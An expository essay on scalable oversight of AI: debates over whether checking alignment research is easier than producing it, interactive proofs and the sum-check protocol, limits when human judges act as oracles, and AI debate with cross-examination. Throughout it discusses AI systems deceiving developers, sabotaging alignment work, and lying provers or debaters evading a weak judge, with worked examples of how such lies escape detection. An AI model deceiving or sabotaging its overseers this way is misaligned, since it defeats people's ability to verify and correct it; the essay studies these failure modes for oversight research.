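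In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave everyday examples of checking being easier than producing. Shoppers can choose a smartphone they could never build, and programmers can confirm a bug that an assistant points out much more easily than they can find it. He acknowledged that the reverse can also be true, since it is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures are easier to check than to forge, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can make one. The examples show that checking is often easier than producing, but given the exceptions, they don't show that this holds for alignment research.

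Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone with a good idea could not convince anyone else of it, and people would have to wait until everybody had the same idea independently. He found this implausible, and thought there would be "big problems anyways" if it were true. The argument should worry anyone who hopes that people will solve alignment without AI, because they too would need to recognise a solution.

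People who can evaluate one another's proposals may not be able to evaluate a machine's. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that researchers judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague. They usually have good evidence that the person is trying to get things right. They have much less such evidence about an AI system, so they would have to rely more on the work itself. People can also be too easily convinced. Cryptographers, for example, have trusted systems that later turned out to be breakable.

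#### Rewarding what looks good

Wentworth made the main objection to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation in a comment on Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth argued that evaluation isn't easier when the main problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. If developers select research strategies that look promising to a human reviewer, they also reward strategies that fool the reviewer.

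He supported the objection with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would strike a reviewer as good alignment proposals, but only a small fraction of these would be good. Others in the discussion supplied illustrative numbers. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ documents would persuade an expert who studied them for a month, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A system that picked a persuasive document at random would then be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If the expert studied them for five years, the number of persuasive documents might fall to 2¹⁵⁰, but the odds would still be about one in 10¹⁵.

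Paul Christiano replied that Wentworth's count also applies to human authors, which would imply that nearly every persuasive proposal a person writes is wrong. He thought that was only partly true. Neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random, and he thought it more informative to imagine handing the work to a clever sociopath. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he expected that doing good work would soon become easier in a long review where well-informed critics point out the flaws.

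Wentworth answered that human authors can follow their own thinking and so can trust the process that led to a proposal, whereas an AI system might reach its proposal in a different way and then give reasoning that people find convincing. The count therefore supports only the limited conclusion that approval can't distinguish correct proposals from merely persuasive ones, so something else in the system or in how people supervise it has to favour the correct ones.

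Leike's position in the same discussion was more modest than his slogan. He thought it unlikely that unaided people would never accept a bad alignment proposal. If that were true, ordinary training on human feedback would be enough. He was more confident that people with AI assistants could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them with the same assistants. That claim depends on the assistants being trustworthy, which Leike named as an unsolved difficulty. Developers would have to know whether people could confirm a given proposal's flaws if somebody pointed them out.

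#### "Easier" and "easy"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano defends the principle for research in general against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment. He thinks the argument is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and that it fits badly with practical experience of research and development, where he finds that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offers this as a judgement from experience, and the post lists most of its disagreements without arguing for them. In the exchange with Wentworth he was more guarded about alignment itself, placing it somewhere between mathematics, where recognising a good answer is far easier than producing one, and subjects that depend on complicated judgements, where it isn't.

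Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because people have found precise definitions of what they are studying, and harder in alignment research because it doesn't have such definitions yet. Christiano replied that people can recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one. Both could be right, because researchers might learn to recognise a good definition and still be unable to judge work that needs definitions nobody has found.

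Wentworth argued in a 2024 post that people evaluate badly, using the objects in his house as examples. If he picked a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator and researched it in depth, he expects he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. In a later comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he gave the example of a sore neck at his desk. He adjusts to the awkward angle of the screen without thinking, the pain comes much later, and it takes him some effort to trace the cause. Customers can easily specify and check some properties of a chair, such as whether it holds their weight, but they tend to leave out others that matter to them.

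The researcher Rohin Shah replied that he and Christiano hold that checking is *easier* than making, while Wentworth's examples show only that checking isn't *easy*. A hidden fault in a refrigerator would count against their claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the fault.

Shah's distinction is sound and answers the examples about household goods, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's argument about alignment, which requires only one property that people must get right to survive and can't verify. Wentworth's candidates are whether an AI system is deceiving its developers, whether it builds another AI system, and whether it understands "human" and "dead" as people do. A plan that relies on checking everything would fail at that one property, even if every other property were easier to check than to produce. A commenter who sides with Christiano replied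 that deception comes in many forms, that people could detect some of them, and that developers could change their training methods in response.

Wentworth also worries that people who can't check a result won't learn from their failures. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Wentworth argues that real clients are often worse off than this one. They may hire someone as confused as they are, or someone who hides the problems, and never notice, so they can't improve by trial and error. He recommends that people who hope to hand alignment research to AI first get better at it themselves, since even partial understanding helps.

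In the discussion of Wentworth's halting example, a defender of the principle accepted that security holes are hard to find, but thought that a correct report of one was easy to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with disguised malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could usually see the trick quickly once somebody explained it. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out. His opponent replied that people would seldom notice such examples even if they were common, and mentioned jury trials, where one lawyer may expose a hole in the other's case without the jury being able to follow. The defender answered that one could still look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred. The contest is reasonable evidence about software, because a program can be run, but many research ideas cannot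 be tested this way. Another commenter listed apparently good ideas, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose faults sometimes took decades to show.

#### Work that experiments can test

Carlsmith argued in 2025 that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In the easiest cases there is a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. Much more of the work resembles ordinary experimental science. If a team reports that a new training method makes models more honest, other researchers have to decide whether the experiment was sound and what it means, but they can repeat it and test the explanation's other predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of judging work like this, thanks to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Progress is slower where these are harder to use, as in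 economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments.

In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and disagreements in these fields last much longer than in the sciences. Carlsmith also includes some alignment research, such as working out how a future AI system might come to deceive its developers, or judging a plan that nobody can test yet. One of his examples is the original proposal for AI debate by Irving and colleagues. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions.

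This division explains much of the dispute. Christiano's appeal to research and development rests mostly on fields with experiments, while Wentworth's refrigerator example includes no test. The division supports Leike's plan for the testable part of alignment research and gives reason to doubt it for the conceptual part. Carlsmith's evidence about the conceptual part is indirect. Long disagreement among people shows that they judge such questions poorly, but he admits it isn't yet clear that AI systems will find the work much harder to do well.

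He proposes to automate the testable research first and use it to help with the rest. AI researchers at the level of top human experts could run many experiments on how to help people evaluate arguments and how to read what goes on inside AI models. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build such researchers without major advances in the untestable research. But the final judgement that these AI researchers are safe to rely on would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the results of many experiments into one conclusion about risk.

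The plan becomes riskier if the AI systems are trying to sabotage the work. Carlsmith would then want to use them only for research whose results people can test directly, and only as a temporary measure. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation because they need it to automate research in biology or product design. He warns that this effort may come too late, since research on making AI more capable often has a metric to improve and could speed up first.

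## What can a judge establish by questioning one machine it does not trust?

A judge who can't evaluate a finished piece of work may still be able to check it by questioning the machine that produced it. Suppose a machine claims that two networks of friends have different shapes, meaning that no renaming of the people would turn one into the other. One network is a ring of six people, each friends with the two next to them. The other is two separate groups of three. Everybody in both networks has two friends, so counting friends doesn't distinguish them. The judge secretly picks one network by coin toss, randomly renames the people in it, and asks the machine which network it came from. If the shapes differ, a capable machine can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the renamed copy gives no clue to the coin toss, so the machine can only guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty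 times in a row is less than one in a million.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses this example because the question was not known to have a short written proof for every pair of networks. With 30 people in each network, there are about 2.7 × 10³² renamings to rule out. The judge ends up convinced but has no proof to show anyone else, because others might suspect the judge of leaking the coin tosses to the machine.

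This kind of procedure is called an interactive proof. The judge works in polynomial time and draws random numbers that the prover can't see in advance, while the prover has unlimited computing power. Completeness means that an honest prover can make the judge accept a true claim with probability above 2/3. Soundness means that no prover can make the judge accept a false claim with probability 1/3 or more. The exact thresholds hardly matter, because a judge who repeats the procedure 101 times and accepts the majority result will be wrong less than 0.4 per cent of the time.

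### The sum-check protocol

The most useful interactive proofs build on the sum-check protocol, which lets a judge check the total of a very large number of terms without adding them up. The number of solutions to a logic puzzle can be written as such a total. For example, in the puzzle "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃", each variable is 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃ equals 1 for every choice of values that satisfies the puzzle and 0 for the rest, so its total over the eight possible choices is the number of solutions. There are three, because x₃ must be 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ must be 1.

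The prover states the total, and the judge checks it in three rounds, one for each variable. They do all arithmetic modulo 101, a prime, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and −12 is the same as 89. In the first round the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown, X₁, and adds up the expression over the four choices of x₂ and x₃. The two terms with x₃ = 0 are zero. When x₃ = 1, setting x₂ = 0 gives X₁, and setting x₂ = 1 gives X₁ + 1 − X₁, which is 1. An honest prover therefore sends X₁ + 1. The judge substitutes 0 and then 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.

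Any prover could find a line that passes this test, so the judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 2, and puts it in place of X₁. The line's value there is 3, and the prover has to show that the remaining sum, with x₁ set to 2, is also 3. The value 2 is neither true nor false, but the expression can still be calculated with it.

Suppose the prover claims there are four solutions. It can't send X₁ + 1, because that line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It needs a different line, such as 2X₁ + 1, whose values are 1 and 3. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, and these two agree at 0. Unless the judge picks 0, the prover has to defend a new false claim in the next round. In the run below, the judge's random numbers are 2, 5 and 4.

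| Round | Honest line | Its value | Lying line | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (judge picks 2) | X₁ + 1 | 3 | 2X₁ + 1 | 5 |
| 2 (judge picks 5) | 2 − X₂ | −3 | 2 + X₂ | 7 |
| 3 (judge picks 4) | −3X₃ | −12 | 7X₃ | 28 |

Each line passes the judge's test, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the value in the row above. After the third round, the judge substitutes all three numbers into the original expression and gets (2 + 5 − 10) × 4 = −12. The honest prover's last value is also −12, but the lying prover's is 28, so the judge rejects the claim of four.

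A lying prover escapes detection only if one of the random numbers falls where the true and false lines agree. The chance of that is at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 3/101, about 3 per cent, over all three. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound as the sum of the highest powers of each variable divided by the size of the number system. A larger prime makes the chance as small as the judge likes. The judge must also keep each random number secret until the prover has sent its line for that round. A prover that knew the judge was going to pick 2 could send 68X₁ + 69, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 modulo 101 and whose value at 2 is the correct 3. It could then answer honestly for the rest of the run.

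With three variables the judge would do better to try all eight choices. The protocol is more useful for something like the guest-list puzzle with 40 guests, when the claim is that no list works. Sum-check can verify this as a claim that the number of solutions is 0. Suppose the puzzle has 170 clauses and no clause mentions a guest twice. The sum runs over 1.1 trillion lists. The judge takes 40 rounds, reads at most 171 numbers in each, and finishes by substituting 40 random numbers into the 170 clauses. A short computer program can do all of this. The prime has to be larger than the number of lists, since otherwise a count that wasn't 0 could leave a remainder of 0. With a prime that size, a lying prover's chance of success is below one in 160 million. The protocol reduces only the judge's work, since an honest prover still has to add up the trillion terms.

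### What a weak judge could verify

According to Chang and colleagues, researchers believed for a while that interactive proofs could not cover all of coNP. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that they cover coNP and a good deal more. Adi Shamir then proved that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. A judge limited to polynomial time could therefore question a single machine that may be lying and verify that the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, on a board of any size.

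The proof turns the game into algebra in much the same way as the puzzle. It writes each move as a series of yes-or-no choices. To express that at least one of two options wins, it combines their values a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). To express that the player can still win whichever option the opponent chooses, it multiplies a and b. The powers in the polynomials would otherwise double with each choice, so the full protocol includes extra steps to reduce them.

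No real machine could do the honest prover's computation for a large board, and later researchers have designed proofs that require less of it. In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs little more time than it takes to read the question. The judge will still catch a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the development from sum-check to short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly, and Chen and colleagues note that such proofs are already widely used in practice.

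Neural networks are harder to check because computers run them with rounded numbers, while sum-check requires exact ones. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, replaces the exact tests with tests that allow a small tolerance. A liar's chance of success stays low as long as its original error is large compared with that tolerance. Methods like this could let a judge confirm that a company ran a particular network on a particular question, but a person would usually still have to decide whether the answer was good.

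### Why human judgement breaks the method

At the end of sum-check, the judge put 2, 5 and 4 into a formula. Now suppose an expert's verdicts replace the formula. A contract has eight passages, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and the expert approves or rejects each one. The number of approved passages is again a sum of eight terms, and a prover might claim that it is eight. The judge could run the three rounds as before, but at the end it would need the expert's verdict on passage (2, 5, 4), and there is no such passage.

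There is always a polynomial that matches the expert's verdicts on the eight real passages and also has a value at (2, 5, 4). That value is a weighted sum of the eight verdicts. The weight on passage 000 is (1 − 2)(1 − 5)(1 − 4) = −12, the weight on passage 111 is 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, and the other six weights are also nonzero. The judge therefore has to ask the expert about all eight passages to calculate the value, which the protocol was supposed to avoid.

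*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models human judgement as an oracle because people answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a formula and evaluate it at points that aren't questions. A result that depends on such a formula doesn't relativize, and Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, as ruling out such results for AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for judges who resemble people. If a computer program can do all the judging, as a proof checker does, its code is available and the algebraic method works.

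The trouble extends beyond sum-check. Chang and colleagues proved that for almost every oracle, some questions in PSPACE have no interactive proof with one prover. To see their example in outline, imagine a million verdicts by an expert, and a prover who claims that the number of rejections is odd when it is even. Finding the true answer takes little memory, because one can go through the verdicts keeping track only of whether the count so far is odd or even. If any single verdict were different, the claim would be true, and an honest prover could convince the judge of it. The liar therefore picks one verdict and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that verdict were different. A judge who asks the expert about 1,000 verdicts has about one chance in 1,000 of checking the one the liar picked, and otherwise can't detect the lie. In debate, a second machine could point the judge to that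 verdict.

The equality with PSPACE holds again for every oracle if the judge only has to accept true claims more than half the time and false ones less than half, by however small a margin. This is no use to a judge in practice, because telling odds of 50.0000001 per cent from odds of 49.9999999 per cent would take an absurd number of repetitions.

Limiting the prover's computing power does not save the judge work in the general case, even though cryptography can stop such a prover from changing its answers. The impossibility proof that Chen and colleagues cite, by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), covers computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers are as unrelated to one another as coin tosses. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM stands for "random oracle model") shows that for some computations of t steps, the number of questions the judge must put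 to the oracle grows in proportion to t, which is no real saving over doing the computation alone. Letting the judge and prover exchange many messages doesn't help.

Their argument resembles the one about odd and even. They construct a computation in which changing any one of t answers can reverse the result. If t is 1,000 and the judge asks 50 questions, it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a single false answer. The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but replaces one answer with a false one. It needs no more computing power than the honest prover, so a defence that works only against provers with limited computing power can't stop it. Barbara and colleagues also prove that when a "yes" depends on a certificate of length t, the prover can't always use messages much shorter than t, even if the judge may consult the oracle far more often.

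How far this result applies to people is debatable. An expert's verdicts are not random, so someone who has seen her reject one indemnity clause can guess how she will judge a similar one. Oracle results have also misled researchers before. They once believed that interactive proofs couldn't cover coNP because there is an oracle for which they don't. The theorem does rule out a one-prover method that works for every possible kind of judgement, so a method with one prover has to assume something about the judgements or about how the result depends on them.

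### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues try both kinds of assumption. They first assume that the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. An oracle would have to give many false answers to alter a robust result, so a random check is likely to find one.

In their most efficient version, the prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question it asks the expert, with the answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change any entry later. It then proves cryptographically that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the expert. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that the judge misses all of them is at most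 (1 − ε) to the power 2/ε, which is always less than 14 per cent. If the fraction is ε or less, the result is still correct.

If the result holds even when 1 per cent of the expert's answers are wrong, the check takes 200 judgements, whether the computation consults the expert 10,000 times or 10 million. Seven separate runs, or 1,400 judgements, bring a lying machine's chance of passing them all below one in a million.

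These figures hold only against a prover that can't break the cryptography. Complexity theorists call such a procedure an argument, and keep the word "proof" for one that works against any prover. The distinction matters more than usual here, because the prover may be much better at mathematics than the people who chose the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give proofs in this sense. If the questions to the expert don't depend on earlier answers, the judge needs about 1/ε judgements, times a factor that grows with the certainty it wants. If the questions come in d stages, each depending on earlier answers, the number rises to roughly d/ε. The prover's messages also get longer as the result tolerates more wrong answers, so the judge saves the expert's time partly by reading more.

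Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't worth much. Their example of a legal contract shows how demanding the assumption is. If the contract has 1,000 passages and the claim is that every one is correct, a single verdict can change the result. The result then tolerates less than one wrong answer in 1,000, and the formula requires more than 2,000 judgements, although the expert could check the whole contract with 1,000.

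One suggestion is to make tasks robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority. That protects against scattered mistakes, but a lying prover can concentrate its falsehoods on one passage. Suppose 15 experts vote on each of the 1,000 passages. Eight false votes are enough to get a bad passage through, so the result can be relied on only if at most 7 of the 15,000 votes are wrong, and the judge needs more than 4,000 judgements. Asking 150 experts about each passage would leave the number at about 4,000. Repetition like this doesn't let the judge check "every passage is correct" with only a few judgements.

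Questions about proportions fit the assumption better. Suppose the judge wants to know whether most of 10,000 customer complaints are justified, and knows that the split is never closer than 60 to 40. A dishonest prover would have to falsify about 1,000 verdicts to reverse the result, so about 20 judgements are enough for one run. But the judge could also answer that question without a prover, by sampling complaints at random. A prover is useful when the rule for combining the verdicts is long and complicated, or when one verdict determines which question comes next.

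People also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less reliable. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated over time and across judges. If most experts share a blind spot, asking more of them makes the same wrong verdict more likely. The protocol would then correctly confirm that the result follows from what the experts say, even though the experts are wrong.

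The second assumption is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The judge then needs to ask the oracle only one question, however many the computation asks. The prover commits to two polynomials, one that encodes its list of questions and one that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point, gets the value of each polynomial there, and asks the oracle whether the second value is the right answer to the first. As in sum-check, a false list of answers can agree with the true one at only a few points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 10, they agree at no more than 10 million of the 2¹²⁸ points the judge can choose from, so the judge will practically never pick one. Barbara and colleagues explain that their own argument fails here because two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so a liar can't change one of the oracle's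 answers without changing almost all the others.

A human expert can't act as this oracle, because the judge's one question is a mixture of all the real ones and means nothing to a person, just as passage (2, 5, 4) meant nothing. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, such as a copy of the web, since anyone can extend a database into a polynomial of low degree. Somebody the judge trusts would still have to compute the extended value from the whole database, just as the contract example needed all eight verdicts. This is feasible for a fixed archive that many judges consult. For human judgement, Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict. Nobody knows whether people's judgements about difficult work are regular enough for such a model to predict.

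Chen and colleagues haven't tried the protocols on real tasks. They list doing so first among the open questions, along with finding out which realistic tasks are robust. Both of their results require the judge to have a description of the computation. The judge knows which questions the expert should answer and how to combine the answers, but is too weak to go through them all. Somebody could write such instructions for a contract. Chen and colleagues leave open what a judge can do when nobody can write them, as when developers train an AI system on a task that no person knows how to perform.

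## What can a judge establish by hearing two machines argue?

If one machine lies about a single expert verdict in a million, a second machine that wins by exposing the lie can point the judge to it. Irving and colleagues turned this kind of contest into a training method called debate.

### The rules of the game

Two machines, Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each gives an answer, and they may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

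Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Switching to Hawaii wouldn't help Alice, because Bali would still be a good reply to Alaska.

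A complete list of the points about every destination, with all the possible replies, would be far too long for the judge to read. A debate can be short because it follows only one sequence of points and replies. A debater wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, so it can attack the weakest. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this rule unnatural. A judge who hears one moving point and one misleading point may still believe the moving one after the opponent has exposed the other.

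The method relies on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues leave experiments to settle whether the claim holds in each setting, since a judge who already believes a lie may not listen to the refutation. They can prove it only for an idealised judge and idealised debaters.

### From one statement to many

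The proofs replace the person with a polynomial-time procedure, H, and let the machines compute without limit. The number of statements then determines which questions the game can answer.

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = yes | P |
| 1 | there is an x with H(q, x) = yes | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes | Σ₂P |
| n | there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃, and so on | ΣₙP |
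| A number that grows as a fixed power of the question's length | the same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

In a debate with one statement, Alice supplies a certificate and H checks it. With two statements, Alice chooses x to make H answer yes, and then Bob chooses y to make H answer no. Alice is sure to win only if she has an x that works against every y.

A debate needs only two statements to settle a claim that something is the best, even though such claims often have no known short proof. In a debate about the shortest round trip through 20 towns, Alice names her trip and Bob names a shorter one if he can. The judge adds up the 20 distances in each trip and compares the totals. If Bob can't name a shorter trip, the judge concludes that none exists, which is correct as long as Bob would have found any shorter trip there was.

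Most complexity theorists believe that each extra statement enlarges the class. When the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE. Turn-limited Go has this form. The first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game. The judge then only has to check that the moves followed the rules and count the score.

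### Why debate reaches PSPACE and no further

Suppose the question is whether a program will answer yes. The program has 1,000 bits of memory, including the bits that track which instruction comes next. The memory can hold 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, so if the program stops at all, it stops within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but nobody could watch it run for that long.

Alice claims that the memory will show "yes" at the end. She writes down the 1,000 bits she says it will hold halfway through the run. Bob says which half of the run she has got wrong, Alice gives the memory's contents halfway through that half, and they repeat the process. After 1,000 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

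If Alice's claim about the end is false, at least one of her two halves is always false, and Bob can pick it. If her claim is true, she gives the true pattern each time, so either half Bob picks is true. The same method works for any program whose memory is polynomial in the length of the question, because the number of halvings and the length of each statement are then polynomial too.

Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A program can find out who wins under optimal play by searching all possible debates, as it would search a game of Go, while storing only the current transcript. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, use this argument to explain why a debate can't handle arguments about things too large for its transcript. The mathematics predates AI debate, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces the idea of all-powerful machines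 convincing a polynomial-time judge to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues.

A judge questioning one machine can also decide any problem in PSPACE, but the proof fails when an expert's verdicts replace a formula. The halving argument still works, because the judge asks the expert only about real cases. Suppose Alice claims that an odd number of the million verdicts are rejections, when the number is even. She has to say whether each half of the list contains an odd or even number of rejections, and at least one of her two statements must be false. After 20 halvings, the dispute is about one verdict, and the judge asks the expert for it. Chen and colleagues showed that one machine can be enough if a few wrong verdicts don't change the result, but here a single wrong verdict reverses it.

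The halving argument works only if the process is deterministic. Suppose a simulation includes a fair coin toss at each of 100 steps, and Alice reports heads every time. Bob can't point to an impossible step, although the whole run has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of happening. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem applies if the question fixes the tosses in advance. They doubt that real machines could learn to play that version, especially when small changes in the simulation have large effects.

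### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must split her total between 1–50, which contains 15 primes, and 51–100, which contains 10. If she gives the correct 15 for the lower half, she has to say 11 for the upper half, and Bob challenges the 11.

| Range in dispute | Alice's split | True split | Bob challenges |
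|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 + 11 | 15 + 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 + 5 | 6 + 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 3 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 76–88 |
| 76–88 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 83–88 |
| 83–88 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 86–88 |
| 86–88 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 86–87 |
| 86–87 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 87 |

After seven halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 87 is prime. The judge finds that 87 is 3 × 29, so Bob wins. The judge has done seven additions and tested one number. If Alice had said 25 and split the count correctly each time, Bob would have ended up challenging a true statement about a single number.

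Each extra halving doubles the range that a debate can cover. To judge a claimed total for all the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, the judge would check 333 additions and test one number. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cited in 2018 would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps to find that total.

The judge only needs to know how to add and how to test one number, not how to count primes. Irving and colleagues consider whether this could work for a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob defends the lemma by citing an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one inference. A judge can sometimes see that its conclusion follows without knowing what the words mean. Alice can't keep moving her objection to new lines, because she committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example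 to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

### Cross-examination

A debater can also cheat by being vague. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent attacks the second count, the debater can say the range includes 5, so the count is right. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater can say the range starts after 5. Barnes and Christiano kept running into this problem in practice debates about physics, where even a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings.

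Their remedy is cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy hasn't seen the later objections, so it can't adjust its meaning to avoid them. If it says the range starts after 5, the honest debater attacks the count. If it says the range includes 5, the honest debater points out that the total counts 5 twice.

With an AI system, developers can create a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate by running the model on the conversation up to that point. For people, Barnes and Christiano suggest teams of two. When a debater suspects that an opponent's answer has shifted, the opponent's absent partner reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The debater's own partner then sees both answers and wins the debate for the team by identifying which one came from the absent partner.

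Cross-examination also extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. In an ordinary debate on the earlier question of whether three colours are enough for a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries, Alice could say yes and make up colours as Bob asked about them. She could often avoid giving two neighbours the same colour, because a debate can cover only a tiny part of the map.

With cross-examination, Bob puts each question, such as "What colour is country 17?", to a fresh copy of Alice that has seen nothing else, so the copy can't adjust its answer to what other copies have said. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a complete colouring, fixed before Bob asks anything. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give two neighbours the same colour. Bob names them, and the judge uses the map's one-page rule to confirm that they are neighbours. If the copies answer at random,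 Bob can ask the same question several times and show the judge two different answers.

The game is very hard for both machines, since Alice has to know a colour for each of 2¹⁰⁰ countries and Bob has to find the one bad border. Barnes and Christiano also suspect that the game has no stable optimal strategy, which they worry would make training unstable. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, but its own copies must agree with one another, and the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where a team loses unless its members all choose the same move, but they can't confer in secret.

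### What other training methods could reach

In July 2020, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger classified several training methods by the hardest questions they could answer at their best. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he says a method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time judge can train the model in such a way that every optimal model answers correctly. His classes include EXP, which contains the questions that a program can answer in exponential time and lies between PSPACE and NEXP. They also include R, which contains every question that some program always answers correctly in a finite time, however long.

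| Method | What happens in training | First list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model copies a person's answers | P | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before a person | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification | A person answers with help from copies of the model, and the model learns to match or satisfy that person | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person with help from models scores behaviour, and an agent learns to earn high scores | PSPACE | EXP |
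| Market making | One model predicts the person's conclusion, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question earlier copies of each other | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages can refer to texts of any length | R | R |

The ideal limit of amplification is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an imagined judge who can put sub-questions to copies of itself, which can do the same. In Hubinger's first proof, each copy carried out one step of a program and passed the full contents of the program's memory to the next copy. This works only if the memory is small enough to write down, which is why he stopped at PSPACE.

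A commenter found a way for the copies to use much more memory. Suppose a program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and fills a memory too large for anyone to read. The question "What is in cell x at time t?" is still short, because x and t have only about 30 digits each. The answer depends on a few cells at time t − 1, so the judge asks copies about those, and they ask about time t − 2, and so on back to the start. Nobody has to see the whole memory, but the chain of questions is up to 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, too deep for any debate to follow to the end. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification and corrected his list within a week.

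Even when optimal play by both debaters leads to a correct answer, the judge hasn't verified that answer, as the prime debate shows. Bob's win proves that Alice made a false statement, but it doesn't prove that her total was wrong. A careless Alice could give the correct total of 25, wrongly split it as 14 and 11, and lose to the same kind of challenge. To conclude from her loss that the total is wrong, the judge has to assume that she would have defended a correct total without error. If Alice wins, the judge can conclude that her total is right only by assuming that Bob would have found any mistake.

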